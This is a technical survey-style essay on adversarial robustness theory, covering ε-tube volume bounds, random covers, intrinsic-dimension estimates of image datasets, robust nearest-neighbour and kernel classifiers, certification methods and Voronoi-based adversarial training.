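Adversarial training often uses balls whose radius is the budget ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that these balls are a poor substitute for the ε-tube because they fill almost none of it when the codimension is high.

Their Theorem 5 compares volumes. In d dimensions, n balls of radius ε fill at most n · V_d · ε^d. From each point of a k-dimensional manifold, a ball of d − k dimensions leads off the data, so the tube's volume is at least V_(d−k) · ε^(d−k) times the manifold's own volume. The share of the tube that the balls fill is therefore at most

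n · (V_d / V_(d−k)) · ε^k / (volume of the manifold).

With n and k fixed, this share falls towards zero as d grows, roughly in proportion to (d − k)^(−k/2). The theorem requires ε to be at most the manifold's distance from its medial axis, so that the tube doesn't overlap itself. The bound on the tube's volume can still be somewhat too high where the manifold is saddle-shaped. This error shrinks as the codimension grows and doesn't affect the conclusion.

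For example, a grid of training points on a flat square in 500 dimensions can be just dense enough for balls of radius ε around the points to cover the square. According to the paper's grid bound, those balls fill at most about 0.6% of the ε-tube around the square. For a 20-dimensional plane in 784 dimensions, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁴ of the tube. The balls fill so little because nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, where the balls are narrow. In the 500-dimensional example, half of the volume is more than 0.9986ε from the square, and at that distance a ball extends only about 0.05ε to the side.

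Theorem 6 gives a lower bound on the number of balls of radius 1 needed to cover the 1-tube of a plane. For a square with sides of length 10 in 500 dimensions, covering the tube takes at least about 8,000 balls, although 64 are enough to cover the square itself. The lower bound grows like (d − k)^(k/2), so it depends on the codimension d − k as well as on k.

Those balls can be centred anywhere. If their centres must be training points on the square, no finite number of balls is enough. A point exactly ε above the square is within ε of only one point on it, the one directly beneath, so the training set would have to contain every point of the square.

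All this seems to contradict Theorem 3, in which d does not appear. The explanation is that Theorems 5 and 6 use balls whose radius equals the budget, while the safe radius in Theorem 3 is half the class gap, which is larger than the budget. With a safe radius of ρ on a flat plane, the balls contain every perturbed input as long as √(ε² + δ²) ≤ ρ, or

δ ≤ √(ρ² − ε²).

Whenever ρ exceeds ε, this allows a positive δ, and the limit is the same in 500 dimensions as in three. A fine enough cover therefore fills the tube in any codimension. This is consistent with the volumes, because a small increase in radius greatly increases the volume of a high-dimensional ball. In 500 dimensions, increasing the radius from 0.5 to 0.55 multiplies the volume by about 5 × 10²⁰.

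A narrow margin between ρ and ε still requires many training points. At ε = 0.5, reducing the safe radius from 1 to 0.55 lowers the permitted cover radius from 0.87 to 0.23. That takes about 14 times as many points for k = 2, and about 4 × 10¹¹ times as many for k = 20. With no margin, the balls alone cannot guarantee robustness between the training points, however many there are. Getting this guarantee at budget ε therefore requires training for a budget larger than ε.

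### Training points that arrive at random

Nobody collects training images on a grid. If they arrive at random, some parts of the support get several before others get any, like a collector of picture cards who keeps finding duplicates. Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, needed a dense random sample for a different purpose, which was to work out how many pieces and holes a shape has. Their argument works for any support with a finite cover:

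- Cover the support with l balls of radius δ/2. Let α be the smallest probability that a random training point lands in any particular one of them.
- The probability that n independent training points all miss a given ball is at most (1 − α)^n, which is no more than e^(−αn).
- The probability that they miss at least one of the l balls is then at most l · e^(−αn).
- If they miss none, every input shares a ball with some training point, and two points in a ball of radius δ/2 are at most δ apart.

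For a failure probability of at most η, it is therefore enough to have

n ≥ (1/α) · (ln l + ln(1/η)).

With several classes, the balls must cover each support separately, and α counts only training points of the right class.

For the unit square and δ = 0.25, small squares can replace the balls as long as their diagonals are no longer than δ. A 6-by-6 grid has 36 such squares. If training points are equally likely to land anywhere, each point lands in a given square with probability α = 1/36, and 295 random points form a cover with 99% probability. Nine points are enough if they are well placed. For k = 20, the calculation gives about 8 × 10²⁶ random points, compared with 10¹⁹ on a grid. Most of the difference comes from halving the radius, which the proof does partly for convenience, so the number of random points needed could be much lower.

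Niyogi and colleagues assume uniform sampling from a manifold, which lets them bound both l and 1/α by the manifold's volume divided by that of a small k-dimensional ball, with a correction for curvature. Real data are not uniform, and the rarest inputs determine α. Suppose that one input in a million is a digit written in an unusual style, far from every other digit with the same label. A training set of 60,000 points has a 94% chance of containing no such example, and a set of a million still has a 37% chance. We would need 4.6 million points to be 99% sure of including one. If the support extends infinitely far, as it does for a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, there are always rarer inputs farther out, and no finite training set covers them all.

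It is much easier to cover most of the probability. As shown earlier, the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy is at least the share of inputs that have a training point of their own class closer than D − 2ε. To estimate that share for a random training set, divide the supports into l pieces, none of them more than δ across. A piece with probability p goes without a training point with probability (1 − p)^n, so it contributes at most p(1 − p)^n to the expected uncovered share. This is never more than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718, because a piece is either likely to receive a training point or too rare to matter much. The expected uncovered share is therefore at most

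l / (en).

The bound doesn't involve α, so it holds however unevenly the data are distributed. On the square with its 36 pieces, about 1,325 random points leave at most 1% of inputs uncovered on average. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension k, so the number of points the bound requires for this weaker guarantee does too.

The required gap between classes can also be allowed to fail for a small share of inputs. Głuch and Urbanke define S(t), for two classes, as the least probability mass that one must remove to leave the classes at least t apart. They prove that the lowest possible adversarial risk at budget ε, meaning the share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified, equals S(2ε). Suppose that removing 0.1% of inputs would leave a gap of D, and that the remaining training points cover all but 1% of inputs closely enough for that gap. The nearest-neighbour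 classifier built from those points then has a robust accuracy of at least 98.9%. Building it requires knowing which training points to remove, and the definition of S doesn't provide a way to find them.

### How many dimensions do images have?

All these counts depend on k, and nobody knows k for real images. Many estimators rely on the fact that the number of data points within a distance r of a given one grows like r^k, so doubling r gives four times as many neighbours on a surface and eight times as many in a solid. A common maximum-likelihood estimator uses this growth rate to infer k from the distances between each image and its few nearest neighbours.

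*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied this estimator to popular datasets, using between 3 and 20 neighbours. The estimated dimensions were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 150,528 numbers per image. As a check, the researchers also estimated the dimension of artificial images from a generator with only 10 inputs free to vary, and the estimates settled near 10.

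In an experiment with generated images, classifiers needed more training images to reach the same accuracy when the images' intrinsic dimension k was higher, but enlarging the images, which raises d, made little difference. This fits the theory that the number of training points needed depends on k and not on d, although the experiment measured ordinary accuracy rather than robustness.

The estimates are probably too low. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) tested the same estimator on artificial images in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. It gave only 34 to 40 when the true dimension was 100, but 8 or 9 when the true dimension was 10, so a check at 10 could hardly have revealed the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) recommends treating estimates from a related method, which uses only the two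 nearest neighbours, as lower bounds.

According to *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026), estimates of intrinsic dimension based on distances tend to be too low, and those based on the angles between neighbours too high. Differences in overall amplitude between data points, which in images can come from contrast, can also distort the estimates of a method that uses both distances and angles. On artificial data generated with 70 dimensions, changing how the method treated the average angle raised its estimate from 22.8 to 66.7.

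Stanczuk and colleagues instead estimated the dimension with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. If the noise is slight, the network's correction points almost straight back to the data manifold. Collecting many corrections around one image shows how many directions lead off the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is its dimension. On MNIST, the estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while maximum likelihood gave 13 or 14 for the whole dataset. The researchers also trained networks to compress and reconstruct the digits, and found that the reconstruction error kept falling as the compressed version grew well beyond 14 dimensions.

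Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, developed a faster diffusion-based method and estimated average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They warn that on images the result depends strongly on the network's architecture. Leung (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved the method correct under realistic assumptions, but errors in a trained network can still make its estimates wrong.

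A dataset may also not have a single intrinsic dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that image classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions. If so, the cover needs a different number of points for each class, and a few high-dimensional classes could account for nearly all the points.

The following table applies the formulas to the estimates. The last column gives the volume-based lower limit on the number of training points for a cube with sides of 1 and a cover radius of 0.25. Real supports are not cubes of this size, so the column illustrates how much the uncertainty about k matters, not how many images a dataset needs.

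| Dataset and source | Estimated k | Factor for halving δ | Least number of points for the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Pope and colleagues | 7–13 | 128–8,192 | 3,500–7 × 10⁷ |
| CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues | 13–26 | 8,192–7 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10⁷–10¹⁹ |
| ImageNet, Pope and colleagues | 26–43 | 7 × 10⁷–9 × 10¹² | 10¹⁹–4 × 10³⁵ |
| MNIST by digit, Stanczuk and colleagues | 66–152 | 7 × 10¹⁹–6 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁶⁰–10¹⁶⁵ |
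| Fashion-MNIST, Kamkari and colleagues | 170 | 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10¹⁸⁸ |

For MNIST alone, the required number of training points ranges from a few thousand to more than anyone could ever collect. In theory, more data should settle the intrinsic dimension, k. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) cites a proof that, for sufficiently well-behaved manifolds, the best estimator's worst-case chance of getting k wrong falls exponentially with the sample size. But Pope and colleagues point out that nobody can be sure an image dataset resembles a sample from a manifold.

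The larger numbers may be too high, because the formulas assume that the data extend equally far in all k directions. A box with two sides of length 1 and 128 sides of length 0.01 has 130 dimensions, but the nine points that covered the square also cover this box at δ = 0.25, because the short sides add little to any distance. Kamkari and colleagues give another example, the surface of a thin doughnut, which is two-dimensional up close but looks like a one-dimensional circle from far away. The number of points a cover needs depends on the dimension at the scale of δ. Diffusion-based estimates use very slight noise, so they may count many directions in which images vary too little to affect the cover.

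For a given k, adding training points shrinks the cover radius slowly, at best in proportion to n^(−1/k). Ten times as many points reduce it by about 16% for k = 13, 5% for k = 43 and less than 2% for k = 130. *MGPO* (2026), a method for distilling large datasets into small ones, takes advantage of this by using 200 random images per ImageNet class instead of all 1,300 or so. According to the paper, using the full class would improve its bound on the cover radius by a factor of only 1.07 to 1.13, but its own formula, (1300/200)^(1/k) with k between 26 and 43, gives 1.04 to 1.07.

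### Learning from structure instead of density

A cover has to be dense because the theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the boundary between the classes. Far fewer examples can be enough if the learning algorithm uses some information about that shape.

The best-known result on how many examples robustness takes is for classes with no gap between them. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2021), Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution, and proved that learning to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations can take of order √d times as many examples as learning to classify ordinary inputs. The cover theorem cannot apply here, because both supports fill the whole space. But the number of examples grows as a modest power of d rather than exponentially, because the learner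 only has to estimate the centres of the two Gaussians.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this result to their Theorem 6, whose lower bound also grows like √d when k = 1. The similarity is limited because Schmidt and colleagues' bound holds for every learning method, while Theorem 6 gives a bound on the number of balls needed to cover a tube.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied separated data, which are closer to the subject of the cover theorem. They assume that some linear classifier, whose boundary is a flat plane, is right on every input under every perturbation of up to r. If r is as large as the data allow, then for any learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its expected robust error after n examples is at least of order d/n. Ordinary error on the same data can fall like 1/n, without the factor of d. Robust learning needs more examples because only one flat boundary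 is robust at this r, and the learner needs enough inputs close to the margin to locate it, while many other boundaries are good enough for ordinary accuracy.

The factor of d disappears if the classes are farther apart than r requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine adversarial training with the perceptron, a simple algorithm that adjusts a linear boundary whenever it makes a mistake. With training perturbations of up to r, the expected robust error is at most of order

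(diameter of the r-tubes / spare margin)² / n,

where the spare margin is the ℓ2 distance that remains between the best flat boundary and the tubes. The result holds for perturbations in any ℓp norm with p above 1, including ℓ∞.

In the parallel-planes example, with k = 20, sides of length 10 and ε = 0.5, the tubes are about 46 across and the spare margin is 0.5. The linear learner then needs about 840,000 examples, times an unspecified constant, to reach an expected robust error of 1%. The nearest-neighbour classifier needs at least 4 × 10¹⁸ examples per plane for its guarantee. The linear learner's guarantee is weaker, since it limits only the average robust error.

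The linear result also requires a flat boundary between the classes. No straight line separates the two circles, so the result doesn't apply to them, although 32 training points were enough to cover them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend their algorithm to kernel classifiers, which are linear only after a transformation of the inputs. For the circles, adding the squared distance from the centre as a third coordinate makes the classes linearly separable. The number of examples needed then depends on how much margin remains after the transformation, which can greatly enlarge a small perturbation.

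## Which learning methods turn a cover into robustness?

A cover and a class gap are properties of the data, but robustness also depends on how the classifier labels points just off the data. The training set has no points there, however dense it is.

### An accurate classifier that stays fragile

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example in which every input is a single number. The "+" class fills the interval [0, 1/4) evenly, and the "−" class fills (1/2, 1]. The method is a histogram classifier, which starts with one box around the training set and keeps splitting any box that holds more than a set number of training points. In one dimension, each split cuts a box in half. An input gets the majority label of the training points in its box, or a default label (here "−") if the box is empty.

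With enough training points, this classifier labels practically every possible input correctly. But the box [1/4, 1/2) never receives a training point, so everything in it gets the default label, "−". An adversary with a budget of 0.1 can push any "+" input above 0.15 into that box. That is 40% of the "+" inputs, so if the two classes are equally common, robust accuracy is 0.8, and more data won't raise it. If the default is "+" instead, the adversary can push "−" inputs below 0.6 into the empty box, and robust accuracy is 0.9.

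A nearest-neighbour classifier can be made robust on the same data with few training points. The class gap is 0.25, so at ε = 0.1 the cover radius has to be below 0.05, and nine well-placed points are enough to achieve this.

More data can make a histogram less robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested nearest neighbours and a histogram on two interlocking crescents in the plane, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.1. As the training set grew, robust accuracy approached 1 for nearest neighbours and 0.5 for the histogram. They suggest that the histogram does worse because its boxes shrink as data accumulate, so more of the space right beside the thin crescents lies in empty boxes, which all get the default label.

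### A condition on distant votes

Many classifiers work by weighted voting. To label a point, they give each training point a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose the label with the larger total. Theorem 12 of Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri gives a condition under which such a classifier becomes robust when the classes are more than 2r apart:

- Take a random input and the ball of radius a around it.
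- For each point in the ball, add up the weight that it gives to training points farther than b away, where b is larger than a. Keep the largest total.
- If the average of this number shrinks to zero as the training set grows, for every choice of a and b, then robust accuracy at any radius below r approaches 100%.

The reason is again the triangle inequality. Suppose an adversary moves an input by a distance a, which is less than r. Any training point within r of the moved input is less than 2r from the original, so it has the right label. Wrong votes can only come from training points farther than r from the moved input, and the condition makes those votes negligible.

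Stone's 1977 theorem on ordinary accuracy limits votes from distant training points only at the input itself. The histogram meets this condition but fails the stricter one, because in an empty box no nearby training point gets a vote.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers that take a vote among several neighbours also meet the condition, as long as the number of neighbours, as a share of the training set, approaches zero as the set grows. A small ball around a typical input then eventually contains more training points than the number of neighbours used, so the vote includes no distant points. For a finite training set, if every input has at least j training points of its own class closer than D − 2ε, then all j nearest neighbours of any perturbed input have the right label. The proof is the same as for a single neighbour.

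Kernel classifiers weight each training point's vote in proportion to K(distance/h), where K fades with distance and h is a width that shrinks as data accumulate. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that these classifiers become robust if K fades faster than any inverse power of the distance. With the Gaussian kernel K(t) = e^(−t²) and h = 0.1, one training point at distance 0.5 outweighs nearly 60,000 at distance 0.6. With a kernel that fades like 1/t², the nearer point doesn't outweigh two of the farther ones, whatever the width.

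Their example of a kernel that fails wrongly describes the classifier as accurate but not robust, when it misclassifies the input −1 even without a perturbation. The possible inputs are −1, labelled "−", which makes up 10% of the data, and 1, labelled "+", which makes up the rest. The kernel's weight stops decreasing beyond a short distance, so at −1 each "+" point still has 96% of the weight of a "−" point. There are nine times as many "+" points, so the classifier labels −1 as "+".

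With the kernel K(t) = 1/(1 + t²), the classifier labels both inputs correctly as h shrinks. But at a distance s from −1 towards the other input, the "−" votes are proportional to 0.1/s² and the "+" votes to 0.9/(2 − s)², so the label flips at s = 0.5. The classes are 2 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would withstand any perturbation smaller than 1. The training set contains every possible input, so δ is zero, but the kernel classifier, though accurate, has only half the robustness that the data allow.

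### When labels are uncertain or classes too close

The condition so far assumes separate classes, but in some problems an input can have either label, with some probability for each. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove that if a nearest-neighbour classifier uses a fixed number of neighbours and the label probabilities vary smoothly, its robustness around such an input shrinks to zero as the training set grows. For example, if 10% of the labels near an input are "−", a group of three neighbours has a 2.8% chance of a "−" majority. A large training set puts thousands of such groups close to the input, and the adversary needs only one of them to have a "−" majority.

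Wang and colleagues also prove that on the order of √(dn log n) neighbours are enough to approach the robustness of the most accurate possible classifier. For MNIST, with d = 784 and n = 60,000, this formula gives about 23,000 neighbours before any constant factor. That is almost four times the number of training images of a typical digit, and they consider it too many to use in practice.

The number of neighbours needed is much lower under a different definition of robustness. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) drops the fixed budget and lets the protected region around each input extend towards the nearest inputs that should get the other label. A nearest-neighbour classifier approaches this goal on every distribution if and only if the number of neighbours grows faster than log n.

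Another approach, adversarial pruning, cleans the training set. Yang and colleagues proposed it in 2019. It deletes as few training points as possible so that the remaining points of different classes are more than 2r apart. For two classes, this is a matching problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Pruning repairs the earlier example in which one of the eight training points on the inner circle had the label "outer". With r = 0.5, the mislabelled point is too close to its two neighbours, and deleting it resolves both conflicts. This raises the cover radius to 0.77, which is still below the limit of 1 at ε = 0.5, so the nearest-neighbour guarantee holds again.

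Wang and colleagues had avoided pruning the data to the largest well-separated subset because that subset can change a lot when the data change a little. Their method first protects from removal the training points whose labels agree with a clear majority of their neighbours and with all points within a set distance. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later proved that simple pruning, followed by nearest neighbours or a fast-fading kernel, approaches the best robust accuracy that any classifier can achieve at that radius as the training set grows. Pruning therefore gives a way to choose which points to remove when classes overlap, which the function S of Głuch and Urbanke left open. The proof does not show how many training points are needed to get close to that accuracy.

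### Three ways to give a network a safe radius

These results don't apply to neural networks, which don't classify by voting. The safe-radius form does apply, and it guarantees that a network has no ε-adversarial examples if δ + ε is less than its safe radius ρ.

**A Lipschitz bound.** Suppose that a network computes one score per class and chooses the highest. At a training point with the right label, let m be the margin by which the right score beats the next. Suppose also that the list of scores, as a whole, has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, so that moving the input by t moves the list by at most L · t. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much, which happens when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. The label is therefore safe up to a distance of

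ρ = m / (√2 · L).

With m = 2 and L = 1, ρ is 1.41. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change ρ, because it multiplies both m and L by 10. For an ℓ∞ budget, the safe radius is smaller by a factor of up to √d, which is 28 for MNIST.

A good value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid bound, but often a very loose one. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, so L = 1, but the product of their constants is 4. Some networks avoid this problem by limiting every layer to a constant of at most 1. Others, such as Khan and colleagues' prototype networks, only encourage smoothness, so the formula gives them no proven safe radius.

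**A certificate at each training point.** An algorithm can instead check the ball around each training point separately. For example, it can calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit of the network can take in the ball. If the lowest score for the right class is above the highest score for every other class, the ball contains no adversarial examples. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the check can fail even when the network is robust.

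Randomised smoothing replaces a network with a classifier that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and chooses the label that the original network gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the more frequent of two labels comes up with probability p, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the smoothed classifier's choice, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is 1.16. Since p is estimated by sampling, the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

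Smoothing can also ruin an accurate classifier. Głuch and Urbanke consider two discs of radius 1 with centres 4 apart, and a classifier that says "left" only inside the left disc. It makes no errors on the data. But once σ exceeds about 0.85, most of the noisy copies of even the left disc's centre land outside the disc, so the smoothed classifier says "right" everywhere and gets half of the inputs wrong. (Their own threshold of 1.48 is sufficient but higher than necessary.)

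Not every training point needs a certificate. One without a large enough certificate simply drops out of the cover, which may raise δ.

**Adversarial training** doesn't prove that any ball is safe, because its search can miss the worst perturbation. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a small network against projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps to raise the network's error while staying within the ball. Afterwards, the error hardly varied near the data, so PGD had little slope to follow and often moved sideways. The fast gradient sign method, which uses only the slope's direction and ignores its steepness, went straight to the decision boundary. So did the basic iterative method, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The network was robust to PGD, which it had trained against, but less robust to the other two methods.

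### Separating thin coverage from a missing safe radius

Under the cover theorem, a trained network can have an adversarial example either because the training set is too sparse or because the network lacks the safe radius that the theorem assumes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments on artificial data help to distinguish these causes, because the class gap and the cover radius are known exactly or almost exactly.

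The CIRCLES training set has 1,000 random points on each of two circles, of radius 1 and 3. A random sample of this size typically has a cover radius of about 0.07, so a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands any budget up to about 0.96, in any codimension. Small networks with 100 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, became steadily easier to fool as the codimension rose, in results averaged over 20 training runs. Coverage can't explain this, since it was nearly perfect throughout, but ordinary training doesn't optimise for a safe radius.

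The PLANES dataset consists of two parallel squares, 2 apart, with sides of length 20. The training points form a grid on each square, and the test points are the centres of the grid cells, which are as far as possible from the training points. This time Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used adversarial training with a budget of 1, equal to the reach. They used grids of three densities, and the table gives the budgets below which the theorem rules out adversarial examples. The limits for flat planes apply away from the edges.

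| Cover radius | Training points | Ideal adversarial training: general limit | Same, flat planes | Nearest neighbour: general limit | Same, flat planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1,682 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 6,498 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

With 450 points, the theorem gives no guarantee even for perfect adversarial training. Each test point lies exactly on the surface of the nearest balls, and any step off the plane leaves all of them. Thin coverage alone could therefore have caused the adversarial examples that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found here, at smaller budgets as the codimension rose.

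This explanation doesn't hold for the denser grids. With 6,498 points, an ideally trained network would be right at every budget below 0.97, so any adversarial example within a smaller budget means that the network isn't constant on the balls around its training points. Adding points improved robustness, particularly in low codimension, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) reported no notable improvement in high codimension. The limits in the table don't depend on codimension, so most of the remaining weakness in high codimension probably comes from the lack of a safe radius around the training points.

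The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors at any budget tested, even with 450 points, where its guarantee only holds up to 0.75. This is because both squares have training points at the same grid positions, so the position nearest to a perturbed input is the same on both squares. The classifier then only compares the heights, and its decision boundary is the plane exactly halfway between the squares. A single training point on each square, one directly above the other, would give the same boundary. If one grid were shifted by half a cell in both directions, training points would sit directly opposite the test points of the other square, and the classifier would fail just above 0.75, as the theorem predicts.

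The experiment therefore overstates the advantage of nearest neighbours over adversarial training. It still shows that adversarial training can miss a simple solution, since a single flat boundary separates the two squares.

### Why gradient training can choose a fragile network

Training may never find a robust boundary that the network can represent. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that this can happen with two-layer networks even when the data form well-separated clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular to each other. Gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, leads to networks that classify new inputs well but have adversarial examples at small ℓ2 distances, although there are robust two-layer networks that fit the same data.

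A flat boundary shows how such a weakness can arise. Suppose there are 100 inputs of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, half labelled "+" and half "−". Any two are √2 apart, so a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on all of them withstands any perturbation smaller than about 0.71. The flat boundary with the widest margin withstands only perturbations smaller than 1/√100 = 0.1. Its score sums small contributions from all 100 directions, so an adversary can shift the input slightly along each one and the effects add up. With 10,000 inputs, the limit would fall to 0.01, although the inputs would be just as far apart.

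In this example, the training set contains every possible input and the classifier labels all of them correctly. So neither a perfect cover nor perfect accuracy is evidence of a safe radius.

### Adversarial training inside Voronoi cells

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, in their 2019 paper, is to change the region that the adversary searches during training. Instead of a ball of fixed radius, it is the training point's Voronoi cell, without the walls between points of the same class. For each training point x, the procedure is as follows:

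1. Find the 10 nearest training points in each other class. For ten classes, this gives 90 points.
2. Starting from x, take a small step in a direction that raises the network's error.
3. Check whether the new position is still at least as close to x as to all 90 points. If it is, take another step. If not, discard the step and stop.
4. Train the network to give the final position the label of x.

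In ℓ2, an algorithm could instead move a position that has left the cell back to the nearest point inside it. In other norms the cells can have awkward shapes, so the procedure stops at the cell's boundary.

This method doesn't need a budget, so the search can go farther where other classes are more distant. If the network learned the training label everywhere in these regions, it would agree with the nearest-neighbour classifier, and the theorem's looser limit on the cover radius would apply. It would also make all of that classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs, which is a drawback when the training set is sparse.

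Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured robustness by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, scaled so that 1 is perfect. On PLANES with codimension 500, Voronoi training scored 0.92 and ordinary adversarial training scored 0.87. On MNIST, they compared their Voronoi-trained network with the network of Madry and colleagues (2018), which was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The two were about equally accurate at budgets up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the Voronoi network had 76.3% accuracy and the Madry network had 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, both scored 0.29, with the Voronoi network less accurate on unperturbed images but more robust to larger perturbations.

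Part of the gap at 0.4 arises because the other network was not trained for that budget. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained it with a budget of 0.4, its score on MNIST rose from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Voronoi training.

A bigger problem is that the paper used only two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method. Both follow the network's gradient and can miss adversarial examples when the gradient doesn't point toward them, so the 76.3% is an upper limit on robust accuracy at that budget.

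One attack in their 2018 results was clearly weak. A nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on MNIST images that an attack on a neural network had perturbed by up to 0.5. But at that budget, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so all images get the same label and no classifier can be right on more than about 11% of them, the share of the most common digit. The 78% measures how badly an attack on one classifier transfers to another. To find out how robust the Voronoi networks are, someone would have to certify them or attack them without relying on gradients.

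### Covering the perturbations instead of the data

Covering the ball around each training point with perturbed copies and training on all of them is impractical, because the ball has the full dimension d of the input space. Covering an ℓ2 ball with balls of half its radius takes at least 2^d of them, which is about 10²³⁶ for MNIST.

Simple classifiers need fewer copies, but still too many. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* If a flat boundary has all the perturbed copies of a training point on the right side, then everything between the copies is on the right side too. The question is how large a ball around the training point fits between copies that are at most r away:

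- With d or fewer copies, there may be no ball at all, because they all lie in one flat slice of the space.
- With d + 1 copies, the largest possible ball has radius r/d.
- With 2d copies, one in each direction along every axis, the radius is r/√d, which is r/28 for MNIST.
- A radius of r/2 takes a number of copies that grows exponentially with d. For MNIST, a calculation with spherical caps shows that it takes at least 10⁴⁹.

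Rajput and colleagues conclude that common forms of augmentation may need to add exponentially many points to produce a substantial margin. They extend the analysis to some non-linear classifiers. Adversarial training needs far fewer points because it searches for the worst one each time, but it doesn't prove that the resulting classifier is robust.

Covers of the perturbation set have recently reappeared in work on text, where an adversary rewrites a sentence without changing its meaning. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study an adversary who tries a finite list of paraphrases on a classifier. A second language model measures how far each paraphrase is from the original, and the budget ε limits that distance. The classifier isn't robust if a listed paraphrase within the budget changes the label, but even if none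 does, an unlisted one might.

They prove that if every allowed change of size up to ε − δ is within δ of some paraphrase on the list, a failed search guarantees that the classifier is robust up to a budget of ε − 2δ. To see why, take the worst change within the full budget ε, shrink it by δ and move to the nearest paraphrase on the list. This paraphrase is still within the full budget, and each of the two steps loses at most δ of progress towards the decision boundary. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, a failed search certifies robustness for 80% of the budget.

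The proof replaces both language models with linear approximations around the original sentence, so it applies only to small changes. The list of paraphrases also has to grow exponentially with the number of independent directions in which the sentence can change. The main experiments use 32 directions, so halving δ requires about four billion times as many paraphrases. If the classifier's final layer is known and fixed, covering a single line in the most dangerous direction is enough, though real paraphrases may not lie along that line.

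### Building robustness out of accuracy

All these methods need large numbers of training points, certificates or perturbed copies. Głuch and Urbanke instead start from a classifier f that is already very accurate, and build a robust one using only f's predictions. Their method cuts the space at random into pieces narrower than the class gap, so each piece contains inputs of only one class. The new classifier gives a whole piece the label that f gives to most of the real inputs in it.

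A piece gets the wrong label only if f is wrong on at least half of its inputs, so the new classifier's ordinary error is at most twice that of f. An adversary can do further damage only by pushing an input across a wall between pieces. The chance that a random wall passes within ε of an input is at most of order kε/D for a smooth enough k-dimensional manifold and a small enough budget. On average over the random cuts, the share of inputs that an adversary can get misclassified is therefore at most

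2 · (error of f) + C · kε/D,

where C is an unspecified constant.

This guarantee holds for much smaller budgets than the guarantee from a cover. With k = 20 and D = 2, the second term stays below 1% only if ε is below about 0.001/C, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier with a fine enough cover withstands budgets close to 1.

The method still needs a dense sample. To find the label f assigns most often in each piece, it needs several real inputs from every piece that matters, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with k, as a covering number does. These inputs don't need labels, which can make them much easier to collect. Głuch and Urbanke suggest replacing them with random points from the piece. This takes no extra data, but it works only if f behaves the same way off the data as on it, and accurate classifiers often don't.

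## How large must a neural network be to meet the conditions?

To have a safe radius, a network must be large enough to represent the decision boundary that the radius requires. When the training set covers the classes finely, the balls of radius ρ around its points fill almost all of the radius-ρ tube around each class, and the boundary must pass between the tubes. As ρ approaches D/2, the tubes nearly touch where the classes are closest. For two concentric circles, the tubes nearly touch all the way round, so the boundary must stay inside a thin ring.

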